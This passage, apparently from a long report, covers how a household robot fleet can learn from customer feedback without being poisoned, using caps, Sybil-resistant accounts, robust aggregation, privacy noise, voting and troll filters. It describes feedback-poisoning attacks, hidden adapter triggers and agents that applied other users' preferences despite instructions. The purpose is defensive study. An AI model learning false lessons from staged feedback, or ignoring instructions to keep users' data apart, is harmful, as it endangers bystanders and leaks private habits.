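Storing an adapter for each household therefore takes little space, but testing them all is a lot of work, because a thousand households would have a thousand different policies, and any of them could behave badly near a staircase. Adapters can also damage skills unrelated to the preference. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, a policy trained on preferences in sequence completed 52% of tasks that involved no preference, compared with 91% after mixed training. However, the mixed version was weaker on preferences about how the robot moves than an adapter trained only on preferences.

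When the company updates W, the old adapter changes a different set of weights, so engineers have to test the combination again. Liu and colleagues add in their survey that good performance on ordinary tasks can't rule out a hidden trigger in an adapter.

The third option is a separate memory of notes and past episodes that the robot looks up when needed, so nobody has to retrain the robot. Its main weakness is the search. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that traced leaks between users to searches of a shared pool, which returned other people's entries. Giving each household its own store avoids this, as long as ordinary software selects the store and the AI can't request a different one.

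Labelling each entry with its owner does not reliably stop a system from applying it to someone else. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that browse websites, arrange services and write code for many users. In one version, the agents could see other people's preferences, labelled by source, and were told not to apply them. When the researchers examined failed tasks, they found that agents had applied them anyway.

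### How a private habit still gets out

Storing each family's adapter separately can't stop the family's preferences from spreading through the recordings. A robot that folds one family's towels in thirds uploads videos of itself doing so. If those videos go into the shared buffer as successes, every robot may learn the fold, even though the family's adapter never left the house. The company can leave such episodes out of shared training or record the preference, p, with each one. Recording p gives the policy a chance to learn to fold in thirds only when somebody wants thirds.

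Research on office software suggests that this kind of leak can happen without malice. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that keep one memory for several users. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores that meaning and later applies it to another user's question, even though that user means the calendar year.

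The researchers wrote 34 such habits, each reasonable for the person who had it, and paired them with later requests from other users. The habit changed the later result in 57% to 71% of runs. They chose pairs in which reusing the habit would cause a mistake, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary offices.

They then had a language model remove personal habits from each record before the agent stored it. In a workplace chat system, this cut contamination from 57% to 6%. In two hospital databases, it fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the agents also stored computer code and the habits survived in the code. Habits that shaped a whole procedure were the hardest to remove. In one database, cleaning reduced the contamination they caused only from 44% to 41%.

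A robot's recorded movements are more like the code than the chat. Deleting the words "fold in thirds" from an episode doesn't remove the folding from the video or the joint positions. And if a robot has learned to hurry through every step of clearing a table, cutting out any single movement won't remove the hurrying.

### Guests, children, carers and neighbours

Isolation by household assumes that a household agrees with itself. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that most research on personalised robots assumes a single user. Their alternative weighs each person's reasons openly. Every option and every reason starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and then:

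E = total strength of reasons for − total strength of reasons against

strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is above 0

strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²), otherwise

Suppose a carer wants an elderly woman to continue her exercises, but she wants to rest. "Continue" starts with a strength of 0.6. The doctor's request (0.5) counts for it and her tiredness (0.8) counts against it, so E is −0.3 and its strength falls to 0.55. "Rest" starts at 0.5, and her tiredness raises it to 0.70, so the robot lets her rest.

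Anyone can follow that calculation and challenge it, which is an advantage over a preference hidden in a network's weights. But the calculation can also be manipulated. If the carer entered the doctor's request three times in different words, "continue" would rise to 0.73 and win. Somebody must therefore merge duplicate reasons and decide who may set the base scores.

Guests are easier, because they rarely need to teach the robot anything that lasts. A guest's preferences can expire at the end of the visit, and the robot can treat anyone it doesn't recognise as a guest. A child can be allowed to ask for a toy but not to change how the robot treats a younger brother. The robot will sometimes misidentify people, so the rules for an unknown person should be the most cautious.

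Privacy is a separate problem when people share a machine. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes shared voice assistants that could reveal one user's sensitive disclosures to the next. It also reports that deleting a memory did not always remove it for everyone. A guest who asks a robot what it normally fetches at night might learn which medicine the owner takes.

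Isolating what a robot learns doesn't protect people harmed by a habit that its owner wanted. A man in a block of flats might reward his robot for getting into the lift quickly, and it might learn to push in before the neighbours have got out. The lesson stays on his robot, but the neighbours have no account and can't correct the robot. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of how household robots handle conflicting human values, requires its scenarios to list everyone the robot's decision materially affects. A company can make the same kind of list when it decides which habits a household may teach, and it can put a way to report problems on the robot itself.

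### What a fleet loses through isolation

If each robot learns only from its own household, a thousand robots may each have to break a glass before they learn to hold wet ones lower down. Collective Experience Learning showed how much robots can gain from pooled experience, but honest staff did all the labelling.

Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off in software agents. Their system, ShareMem, keeps each person's preferences private but pools general advice on how to do a task. On web browsing tasks, this raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over agents that learned only from their own user. Sharing added 4.10 points when an agent had no experience of the website, but only 1.30 when it had about half of the relevant experience and nothing when it had nearly all of it.

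Poor lessons also did more damage when agents shared them. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, the score fell by 5.90 points with sharing and 1.53 without. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the isolated agents had only advice about other websites. But a lesson that closely fits the current task can plausibly do more good if it is right and more harm if it is wrong.

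When a robot company pools feedback from many households, the sharing helps most in situations that a single household rarely meets. Those are also the situations where a small group can most easily dominate the feedback.

### When a local lesson may become a shared one

A *promotion rule* is a compromise. Every lesson starts at home and reaches other robots only after independent households confirm it. It could work like this:

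1. The robot learns the lesson locally, in its household's memory or adapter.
2. The company writes down the general part, such as "hold wet glasses lower down", and leaves out private details such as whose glasses they were.
3. It chooses other households at random and looks for the same situation in their existing recordings. Each household counts once, however many episodes it has.
4. If their recordings support the lesson, staff check it for harm to people and try it themselves.
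5. Staff record new demonstrations of the lesson, and only those enter shared training.

ShareMem already does something like the first two steps. It cleans up each user's lessons before merging them into the pool, and in a coding test this produced fewer shared entries and better scores than writing lessons to the pool directly. But it doesn't require a second user to confirm a lesson, so one determined liar could still add a false one.

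Choosing households at random makes it harder for a group to supply all of them. Suppose ten of the fleet's 1,000 households belong to the doorway group. If the company accepts any three households that volunteer, the group can supply all three. If the company draws three at random, the chance that all three belong to the group is about 0.01³, or one in a million. That assumes each household is real, so the company also has to stop one person from running many accounts.

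Households chosen at random can still be connected. A carer who visits five homes may teach the robots the same habit in all of them, and an agency that trains 50 carers could spread it much further. The company should count homes that share a carer, a landlord or an installer as one source. Independent people can also make the same mistake, as when ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. The evidence in step 3 should therefore include not only whether owners were pleased but also things the robot can measure, such as broken glasses and collisions.

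Confirmation takes time, especially for rare situations. In the doorway example, each robot meets a person in a doorway about once every 25 days. Thirty random households would together produce about ten such episodes in eight days, which is a tolerable wait. A situation that makes up 0.01% of episodes comes up once every 500 days per robot, so the company will usually have to rely on staff trials instead.

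The fifth step costs money, but it addresses the problem Yang and colleagues found in stored code. They suggest having an agent write a new solution from a cleaned description instead of reusing the stored code. Recording new demonstrations does the same for a robot, because it doesn't carry over any odd movements from the customer's recording. Nobody appears to have tested the whole rule on a robot fleet, so a company should expect to adjust the numbers.

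### Recording where each lesson came from

None of this works unless the company records the provenance of its training data, meaning which user, robot and software version each piece came from. For a learning fleet, the record should also show which adapter and preferences were active, who supplied the outcome label, and whether the runtime check changed a movement. If the check slowed the robot's hand, the log should keep both the movement the policy commanded and the one the robot made. Otherwise, a policy that keeps commanding lunges at people will look gentle in the recordings.

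In their survey, Liu and colleagues advise companies to separate execution logs, human corrections, simulated runs and trusted validation data before using any of them for updates. They warn that a false correction can teach a robot that a blocked action is safe or that it may cross a restricted area. They recommend treating feedback as untrusted until someone has validated it. Companies could apply this advice by giving each kind of record its own store and permitted uses.

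| Record | Where it comes from | What the company can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Execution logs | The robot's sensors and software | Working out what happened, and training once staff or software have checked it |
| Human corrections | Customers, carers and remote operators | Household lessons, and suggestions for promotion |
| Simulated runs | A simulator or world model | Extra practice, but not proof that a real robot is safe |
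| Trusted validation data | Staff in controlled trials | Testing new policies, never training them |

Mixing records from different sources in one store can make weak evidence look strong. If a world model turns one customer's recording into 500 practice episodes, they look like 500 independent examples of the same lesson, even though they all depend on one person. Every generated episode should therefore carry the tag of the household the recording came from.

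Keeping validation data separate also helps avoid OpenAI's mistake of judging an update partly by the kind of approval used to train it. Customers shouldn't be able to add to the validation data, and engineers shouldn't add customer recordings to it when it runs short.

European law requires manufacturers of the machines it covers to be able to keep logs of interventions and safety software versions for five years. For machines with evolving behaviour, it also requires data on safety decisions made by software to be kept for a year. These records are only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so a company needs other records to trace a bad habit back to the people who taught it.

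Even a complete record shows only where a lesson came from, so a label can be fully traced and still be false. With the record, though, the company can find everything else that came from the same account and remove it if necessary.

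## Limiting how much one person or group can teach

Once a company knows which account each lesson came from, it can limit how many lessons it uses from each account. The same limit applies to trolls, careless users and people who give feedback in good faith.

### A cap on the doorway

Over a week, the ten people in the doorway example stage 700 episodes, while honest users supply 280. If the company counted at most two episodes per user, per situation, per week, only 20 of the group's episodes would count. If the honest episodes were spread across enough people that nobody exceeded the cap, all 280 would still count, and the group's situation share would fall from 71% to 6.7% (20 of 300). The group would need 350 accounts to get back to 71%.

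The company doesn't have to throw the extra episodes away. It can keep them all and give each one less weight:

weight = the smaller of 1 and 2 ÷ (that user's episodes of this situation this week)

Someone who stages 70 doorway episodes gets a weight of about 0.03 for each, or 2 in total. Spreading the weight across all the episodes also stops the attacker from choosing which two count, which they could do if the company used only the first two.

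The cap has to apply during training as well as when episodes arrive. After a failure, the search in *Learning from Fleet Experience* picks only ten successes to practise. Twenty episodes from the doorway group could fill all ten places, even though they make up only 6.7% of the doorway data. Allowing each household one place in the results would reduce this risk.

Attackers can also exploit the way the software sorts episodes into situations. If it treats "doorway with a red umbrella" and "doorway with a blue umbrella" as different situations, ten people with umbrellas in five colors get 100 counted episodes a week instead of 20. The company therefore needs a limit on broad groups of situations, such as all encounters with people in narrow spaces, and another on each user's total feedback.

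Limits on accounts don't affect people without accounts, such as the protester in Philadelphia or the children in Osaka. To limit their influence, the company can cap how much the robots learn from any one place and time. If twelve deliveries fail in the same atrium on the same afternoon, the company could count them as one failure.

### When two a week is still too many

A weekly cap works well in the doorway case because honest users supply 280 episodes a week. If honest users met the situation only three times a week, the group would supply 20 of the 23 counted episodes, or 87%, even with the cap.

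As in the promotion rule, the company can wait until enough independent people have taught the situation before it changes the shared policy. If each person counts equally and the company requires m teachers, a group of a people can supply at most a/m of the feedback. A group of ten could meet a minimum of ten alone. With a minimum of 50, its share would be at most 20%, but the company would have to wait for 40 honest teachers. At three a week, that would take more than 13 weeks.

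Human review is often quicker because rare situations produce few recordings. Watching 23 five-minute episodes takes about two hours, a reasonable amount of work when somebody could get hurt.

A group supplying 20 counted episodes a week would also reach 100 in five weeks, and the experiments on poisoned data suggest that the number of bad examples can matter as well as their share. The company could therefore add a lifetime limit of, say, four episodes per user per situation, which would hold the group to 40 in total. If honest users met the situation three times a week, they would supply 156 episodes in a year, and the group's share would fall to 20%. With only the weekly cap, its share would stay at 87%.

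Old feedback should expire too, because homes and robots change and an undiscovered false lesson shouldn't stay in the training data forever. But expired episodes must still count towards a user's lifetime limit. Otherwise the group can replace its 40 episodes whenever they expire. Expiry also removes honest examples of rare situations, so staff may need to check and keep some of them.

### Making extra accounts expensive

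*Sybil accounts* are many accounts that one person or group runs to look like independent users. Many websites try to stop them by sending a code to a phone number, but dealers sell these verifications in bulk, and they can be very cheap. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan during the year to July 2025.

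At those prices, the 350 accounts that would defeat the doorway cap cost about $91 in the United States, $35 in Britain and $1,700 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Even at 21%, 350 working American accounts would cost only about $430, including the failed purchases.

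A robot company has better options than a website, because its users need a physical machine.

| Check | What the attacker must do | How the attacker might get round it | Privacy price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase record | Buy or rent a robot for each supposed household | Use second-hand robots, or a business that owns many | Ties recordings of a home to a name, an address and a payment |
| Robot hardware identity | Record each episode on a genuine robot, which signs it with a secret key stored in a chip | Stage scenes on a genuine robot, or extract the key | Gives every recording a permanent serial number |
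| Account age | Wait months before a new account has any influence | Buy old accounts | Requires the company to keep account histories for longer |

These checks are most useful for applying the cap to robots as well as to people. The doorway group needs only five robots to stage 100 episodes a day, and five robots could serve 350 accounts if the company allowed it. A cap of two doorway episodes per robot per week would cut the group from 700 episodes a week to ten. Getting back to 700 would take 350 robots, which would cost $1.75 million at a hypothetical $5,000 each.

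A cap on feedback per robot is unfair to a care home where 40 people share one machine. The company could give such places a higher cap after verifying that they exist, but it should still count each home as one source when it checks whether independent households agree.

Requiring a minimum account age offers weaker protection. It stops a teenager who opens an account after seeing a funny video, but a more determined attacker may be able to buy an older one. The Cambridge researchers found small dealers who resell existing accounts or create and "farm" them. The requirement also excludes feedback from new owners, who are likely to notice problems that other owners have got used to.

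A company can detect fake devices without purchase records by checking which devices have been physically near each other. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) describes "ghost riders", fake cars that researchers created with software in the navigation app Waze. The researchers proposed recording when two devices were close together. A ghost rider can't be physically near a real driver's phone, so it can connect to the rest of the network only through the few real phones its owner has. Software could therefore detect even a thousand ghost riders as a cluster with few links to other devices. This could work for robots that pass one another in a warehouse, but most home robots are never near each other. The recorded encounters would also show the company who was near whom.

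#### Limits without names

A company can enforce a cap without knowing who is submitting feedback. Yun et al. (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, set out a draft internet standard for websites that could be adapted as follows:

1. The company checks that a robot is genuine and issues it a digital credential.
2. To submit a doorway episode, the robot uses the credential to make a token for "doorway, this week". It can make only two valid tokens for that label.
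3. The company checks that the token is valid and that nobody has used it before. The token doesn't reveal which robot made it, or whether two tokens came from the same robot.

Cloudflare, an internet security company, says the same general approach can limit users or block a malicious one without identifying or tracking them, but that work on a standard is at an early stage.

Anonymous tokens give robot users less privacy than they appear to, because a video of somebody's kitchen can identify the household whatever token comes with it. If the company can't link submissions, it also can't find and delete everything a troll has taught. The tokens therefore suit simple ratings better than recordings that may be used to train a shared policy.

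### Combining households without letting one dominate

A cap limits how many episodes count, but one strange episode can still have a large effect. *Robust aggregation* limits that effect by combining many contributions so that a few extreme ones can't dominate.

Each contribution here is an *update*, the change that one household's data would make to the numbers in the policy. In *federated learning*, each participant calculates its own update and sends that instead of its data. The two AgiBot fleets pool everyone's episodes, so a company with a similar system would first have to calculate a separate update for each household. If it calculated one for each episode instead, people who submitted more episodes would have more influence.

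Suppose nine households want to change some number in the policy by 0.1 and a tenth wants to change it by 5.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the n updates and divide by n | 0.59 |
| Clipping | Shrink any update larger than a limit τ down to τ, then take the mean (here τ = 0.2) | 0.11 |
| Median | Take the middle value | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the f largest and f smallest, then average the remaining n − 2f (here f = 1) | 0.1 |

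A real update contains millions of numbers. The median and the trimmed mean handle each number separately, while clipping usually measures the length of the whole update, ‖x‖, and shrinks all its numbers by the same proportion:

clipped update = x × min(1, τ / ‖x‖)

All these rules depend on honest people outnumbering attackers. If seven of the ten households belonged to the doorway group, the group could set the median to whatever it wanted. Robust aggregation therefore works best after caps and account checks have reduced the group's situation share.

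It also matters whether participants get equal votes or votes weighted by how much data they hold. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness*, compared eight ways of combining updates from groups of four to six hospitals. (A *Byzantine* participant is one that may send anything at all.) In a set of skin images, one hospital held 53.4% of the training data. A median weighted by the amount of data therefore always picked that hospital's values, and the other five hospitals had no influence. When that hospital attacked, the model's accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing.

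Malkani also measured the damage from the attack separately from the damage from losing the hospital's honest data. The attack accounted for 25.1 percentage points of the damage with the weighted median but only 3.8 with an unweighted one. A hotel chain with hundreds of busy robots could have the same power over a fleet. Malkani advises removing outliers with every participant counted equally, and applying weights only afterwards.

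Attackers can also stay within the range of honest updates. In a heart disease data set, Malkani tested a malicious update that differed from the honest average by only one standard deviation. Under the median, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points, while under plain averaging it hardly changed. A robot's customers would find this attack difficult because they can't write an update directly and can only supply episodes and see what happens. Malkani's models were also much simpler than a robot policy, so the percentages don't transfer. The problem with unequal weights, however, follows from the arithmetic and applies to any fleet.

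### Guarantees from random noise

Clipping and medians make attacks harder but give no limit on how many attackers a fleet can withstand. *Differential privacy* can provide one. Researchers developed it to stop published results from revealing anybody's data. It makes the result depend very little on any one person, which also limits what one person can teach.

For a fleet, the useful version protects whole users instead of single episodes. The training program clips each user's total contribution and adds random noise. Now compare training with and without k attackers. For any outcome, such as a policy that squeezes past people:

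chance with the attackers ≤ e^(kε) × chance without them

Smaller values of the number ε (epsilon) mean stronger protection. Suppose honest feedback alone has a 1% chance of producing a policy that squeezes past people. With ε = 0.1, ten attackers can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 1, the formula allows them to multiply it by about 22,000, which would exceed 100%, so the formula sets no useful limit.

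Most practical systems also have a small chance, δ (delta), of exceeding the basic limit. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) gives the extra term for k users, which is added to the right-hand side:

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ten attackers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds less than 0.02 percentage points. Both this addition and the main term grow quickly with k, so 350 Sybil accounts would make the guarantee useless.

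Repeated updates weaken the guarantee as well. Under the simplest accounting, ten updates that use the same people's feedback, each at ε = 0.1, add up to ε = 1. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but a fleet that retrains every few minutes would still use up its protection quickly.

Other researchers have used the same inequality to derive more direct guarantees. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) measures how far an attacker is from a chosen goal and proves that altering a limited number of examples can't fully close that distance. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) calculates how many malicious users a system can have before a particular prediction might change.

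*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to policies that learn from recorded episodes. In Freeway, a simple road-crossing game, the method guaranteed at least half the normal score with up to 7.17% of the episodes poisoned, or about 70 of 976. In the game Breakout, it guaranteed the same with up to 2.05% poisoned, or about 75 of 3,648.

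The noise reduced performance even without an attack. At the highest noise level tested, one training method's average score in Breakout fell from 385 to 268, and another's fell from 389 to 103. The score for a simulated running cheetah, which moves its joints continuously as a robot does, fell less, from 96.5 to 83.4.

A guarantee of half the normal score is little reassurance for a robot near people. It also covers only the average, so a policy could meet it and still behave terribly in doorways. Liu and colleagues also offer guarantees for single decisions, but these rely on counting votes among a fixed set of actions. For the cheetah, they guaranteed only the overall score.

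### Guarantees from voting

Another approach is to split the training data, train a separate policy on each part and let the policies vote. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, used this method for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. A fixed formula assigns each episode to one part, so changing one episode can affect only one of the policies. If attackers change K episodes, they can turn at most K votes, and each turned vote narrows the gap between the top two choices by at most 2. The winning action is therefore safe if:

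votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2K

Suppose 50 policies vote on what to do in a doorway, and 38 choose to wait while 12 choose to squeeze past. Waiting leads by 26 votes, so it still wins if up to 12 episodes are poisoned. The doorway group supplies 20 a week even under the cap, so that result is no longer guaranteed. A robot company can do better by assigning people, rather than episodes, to policies, so that everything one person teaches goes to the same policy. Ten people can then change at most ten votes, however many episodes they stage, and waiting still wins.

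This protection requires a lot of data. If the 280 honest doorway episodes are divided among 50 policies, each gets only five or six a week. The robot or a nearby computer must also run all 50 policies for each decision.

Critical decisions can be the easiest to attack because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the vote can be especially close on them. They tried adding up votes over several recent moments, which helped in Freeway, where the right action often stays the same for a while. In Breakout and a driving simulation, where the right action changes more quickly, counting each moment separately was often better.

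Voting suits a choice such as "wait", "pass" or "ask for help" better than the movement of an arm. Fifty policies will rarely produce exactly the same joint positions, so there may be no winner. Averaging their outputs can be dangerous, because if 25 policies steer left around a person and 25 steer right, the average goes straight towards the person. A company could use the vote to choose between a few kinds of behaviour and have engineers build the movements for each from data that customers can't change.

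### Earning influence

A fixed cap treats a newcomer the same as a user who has been helpful for five years. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a way for users of recommender systems to earn more influence by being useful.

Suppose the system predicts how much Anna will like a film. Ben rates the film, and his rating changes the prediction. Later Anna watches it and gives her own rating. If Ben moved the prediction closer to Anna's rating, he gains influence over her future recommendations. If he moved it further away, he loses some. The system limits Ben's next rating so that:

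most harm it can do ≤ net benefit from his earlier ratings + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c is the total damage its designers will accept, measured as extra error in the predictions. If c = 1 and n = 350, each newcomer can at first do at most about 0.003 of damage. All 350 accounts together can do no more than 1, after subtracting any good they did. People who want influence also have a reason to rate honestly.

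A robot company could do something similar by predicting whether a movement will succeed. A household's labels would change the prediction, and staff would later test the movement to see whether the labels had made the prediction more accurate. This resembles a trust score, but it sets a fixed limit on the net damage each account can do.

Resnick and Sami's calculation lets helpful ratings offset harmful ones, which is a serious problem for robots. Somebody could label a thousand dishwashing episodes correctly, then use the credit to teach robots to squeeze past people. A small improvement in dishwashing doesn't make up for an injury, so credit from harmless jobs shouldn't carry over to situations that could hurt someone. The system also counts only the immediate effect of each rating. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker might cause more damage by misleading later predictions. This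 is a particular concern for a policy that collects its own next batch of data.

The protection also loses useful information from honest people. The amount lost from each person grows roughly with log(n/c). With c = 1, preparing for 35,000 fake accounts instead of 350 raises the logarithm from 5.9 to 10.5, so the loss nearly doubles. Resnick and Sami proved that any system that restrains people who guess at random must also restrain honest newcomers, because the two look alike until they have given many ratings. If attackers can create unlimited accounts, a system can be safe only by ignoring everyone. This is the strongest reason to tie influence to something scarce, such as a real robot.

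### People who exaggerate

Some users exaggerate their real preferences to get more of what they want. Suppose five people say how far away a robot should pass: 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The mean is 0.88. If the first person claims to want 0 metres, the mean drops to 0.76, closer to the 0.6 that person really wants. The median is 0.9 either way, so exaggerating would not help them if the robot used the median.

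People can exaggerate even when they only choose the better of two episodes, because many systems treat consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. In the usual formula, someone who picks the closer pass 60% of the time prefers it by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, while someone who picks it 99% of the time prefers it by about 4.6. A user with a mild preference can therefore make it look about eleven times as strong by choosing the same way almost every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, when a common training method learns from such imprecise choices, people generally do better by exaggerating, and that exaggerating more always helps more.

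*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest person in a group of k can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method. In the paper's example, a person who disagrees strongly with everyone else exaggerates about a feature that nobody cares about, which pulls the whole policy in that person's direction.

They also proved that a method in which nobody gains by lying can, in the worst case, produce a result k times worse for the group than the best policy. The proof uses a famous voting theorem that any rule nobody can manipulate must either obey one fixed voter or choose between one fixed pair of options, and either can be a bad way to run a fleet.

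Their compromise estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature and is cautious where the estimates are uncertain. People can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, provided these cover a wide enough range of behaviour. The method assumes the company can adjust every feature independently. That may be reasonable for the robot's speed and the volume of its voice, but in a narrow doorway the robot can't both keep its distance and get through.

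These methods deal with people who misreport what they want. Only the fixed safety limits deal with a troll who truthfully reports wanting robots to frighten people.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a research review, treats collecting feedback as part of the same problem. Besides choosing a formula, a company decides whom to ask, which episodes to show them and what they gain by answering. If the company picks the episodes, for instance, a group can't approve scenes that its own members staged.

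### Honest users with rare needs

The most serious objection to all these limits is that they can block feedback from people who need something unusual. Suppose 30 of a fleet's 1,000 households include someone who uses a wheelchair, and all 30 object when the robot parks in front of a ramp. If the other 970 households have no ramp, their updates contain nothing about it, so the median is zero and the fleet doesn't learn to keep ramps clear. Thirty attackers with an unusual demand would produce much the same pattern of updates.

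*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a better formula can't fully solve this problem. Suppose eight of ten households send 0 and two send 1. A rule that must recover the honest value despite any two attackers has to return 0, because the two could be attackers and the other eight all sent 0. But if all ten are honest, the true average is 0.2, and the rule has ignored two households with a real need. A company that prepares for more attackers may therefore ignore more honest people.

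Malkani's hospitals show the same effect. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital had only 30 patients and sent the most unusual updates. The robust methods gave it roughly half to two thirds of the weight it would have had if all hospitals counted equally. In the skin images, several methods discounted the largest hospital instead because its updates were further from the others, so having unusual updates mattered more than being small.

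*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains why such differences also weaken the defence. Attackers can shift the result only from one honest value to another, so they can move it much further when honest people differ widely than when they nearly agree. Privacy noise may also make rare honest updates harder to tell apart from malicious ones, according to *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026), which offers this as a way of thinking about the problem rather than a general law.

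Some systems try to help minorities by giving extra weight to the people they serve worst. That makes those people's updates larger, so a filter that removes large updates may exclude the people the company wanted to help. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FUSE* with image and news classifiers. A filter based on size rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served honest participants, and up to 92% under the worst attack. It caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious updates.

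Their alternative uses a small trusted data set, with 20 labelled examples of each category, to check whether an unusual update could have come from an honest mixture of those categories. It rejected less than 10% of the updates from the worst-served honest participants and caught 86% to almost 100% of the malicious ones. However, an attack that imitated an honest mixture still cut accuracy on one image task from 82.4% to 65.6%. When the system was set up for four attackers but there were none, the influence it preserved for the people it was meant to help fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

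A robot company could run staff trials with people whose needs are rare. If it invites several wheelchair users to test the robot around ramps, their recordings can be included in shared training even if 970 other households have no ramps. These trusted examples only cover needs that somebody thought to include, so the company should also have a person review feedback that exceeds a cap or that a filter rejects. Thirty similar complaints about ramps, for example, would be a good reason to visit a few of the homes.

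A household's own memory or adapter can handle many rare needs, and the caps on shared training needn't apply there. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives some theoretical support for letting groups differ. It describes a method for deciding whom to interact with that limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds for every honest group at once, even if their tastes conflict. The guarantee doesn't cover robots that all run one policy, where someone still has to choose a default. A delivery robot meets strangers who have never taught it anything, so keeping ramps clear has to be part of the shared policy even if only 3% of households ask for it.

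## Detecting unreliable teachers and false lessons

Caps limit how much each person can teach a robot, but they don't identify false lessons. Wheelchair users who want clear ramps and a group that wants robots to squeeze past people could both stay under the cap. To tell them apart, a company has to examine the feedback and the people who gave it.

### A test in which half the teachers lie

In SafetyMix, a 2022 benchmark by Ju and colleagues, a small language model learns to sort messages into safe and unsafe from about 200 examples, labelled by simulated users who each label about ten. In the main test, half of the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and half are trolls, who mislabel 80% of the time. The researchers then test the model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rate weights safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

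With only helpers, the error was 4%. With trolls, it rose to 31% under ordinary training. The main filters work like this:

1. Split the training examples into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the others, and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen. Repeat for every part.
3. Compare each user's labels with the predictions.
4. Remove suspicious examples, suspicious users or both. The example filter deletes every label that disagrees with its prediction. The user filter deletes everything from anyone whose labels disagree too often. The combined filter deletes those users first, then the remaining labels that disagree.
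5. Train a new model on what is left.

Suppose the user filter allows up to 50% disagreement. If a user gives ten labels and eight of them disagree, the filter deletes all ten. If only two disagree, the user filter keeps all ten, but the combined filter deletes the two that disagree.

This table gives the error rates for several kinds of troll. The last column shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

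| What the trolls do | Ordinary training | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Usually give the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
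| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Supply only unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Removing whole users is wasteful because even these trolls get some labels right, and it leaves in the mistakes of everyone below the limit. The combined filter does better on both counts. A gentler method scores each label partly on its own merits and partly on the user's other labels:

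score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust in a label is the probability the model assigned to it. With α = 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, but 0.4 if their average is 0.2. Deleting low-scoring labels cut the main error to 15% and did no harm when all the users were helpers.

### Why the filters fail on staged danger

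The last row of the table is the most worrying for a robot company. When trolls supplied only unsafe messages and marked them safe, five of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tried did worse than ordinary training, and the sixth matched it. The user filter had the highest error, 38%, although every example it deleted came from a troll.

Ju and colleagues suspect that a lack of correctly labelled examples of the same difficult messages was part of the problem. A robot could have a similar problem if a user stages dangerous episodes and marks them as successes, especially if few other users encounter that situation.

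In the doorway example, the filter would delete honest users' labels and keep all of the group's. The group supplies 71% of the labels, so a model trained on the full set learns that waiting is usually a failure and squeezing past is usually a success. All 100 of the group's labels match those predictions. The honest users marked 27 waits as successes and 8 squeezes as failures, so 35 of their 40 labels contradict the predictions. Deleting those 35 would give the group an even larger share of the labels.

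If the company first applies the weekly cap, the group accounts for only 6.7% of the doorway feedback, and the predictions should follow the honest users. A filter that looks for disagreement therefore needs either caps or a set of staff-labelled examples.

SafetyMix is a small test in which half the users are simulated trolls, a larger share than a fleet is likely to have. Its error rates are useful for comparing filters but don't predict how many false lessons a robot would learn.

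### What real users taught BlenderBot 3x

Meta later trained a new version of BlenderBot 3, called BlenderBot 3x, on feedback from BlenderBot 3's public launch. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe this work in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 30% of users had such conversations.

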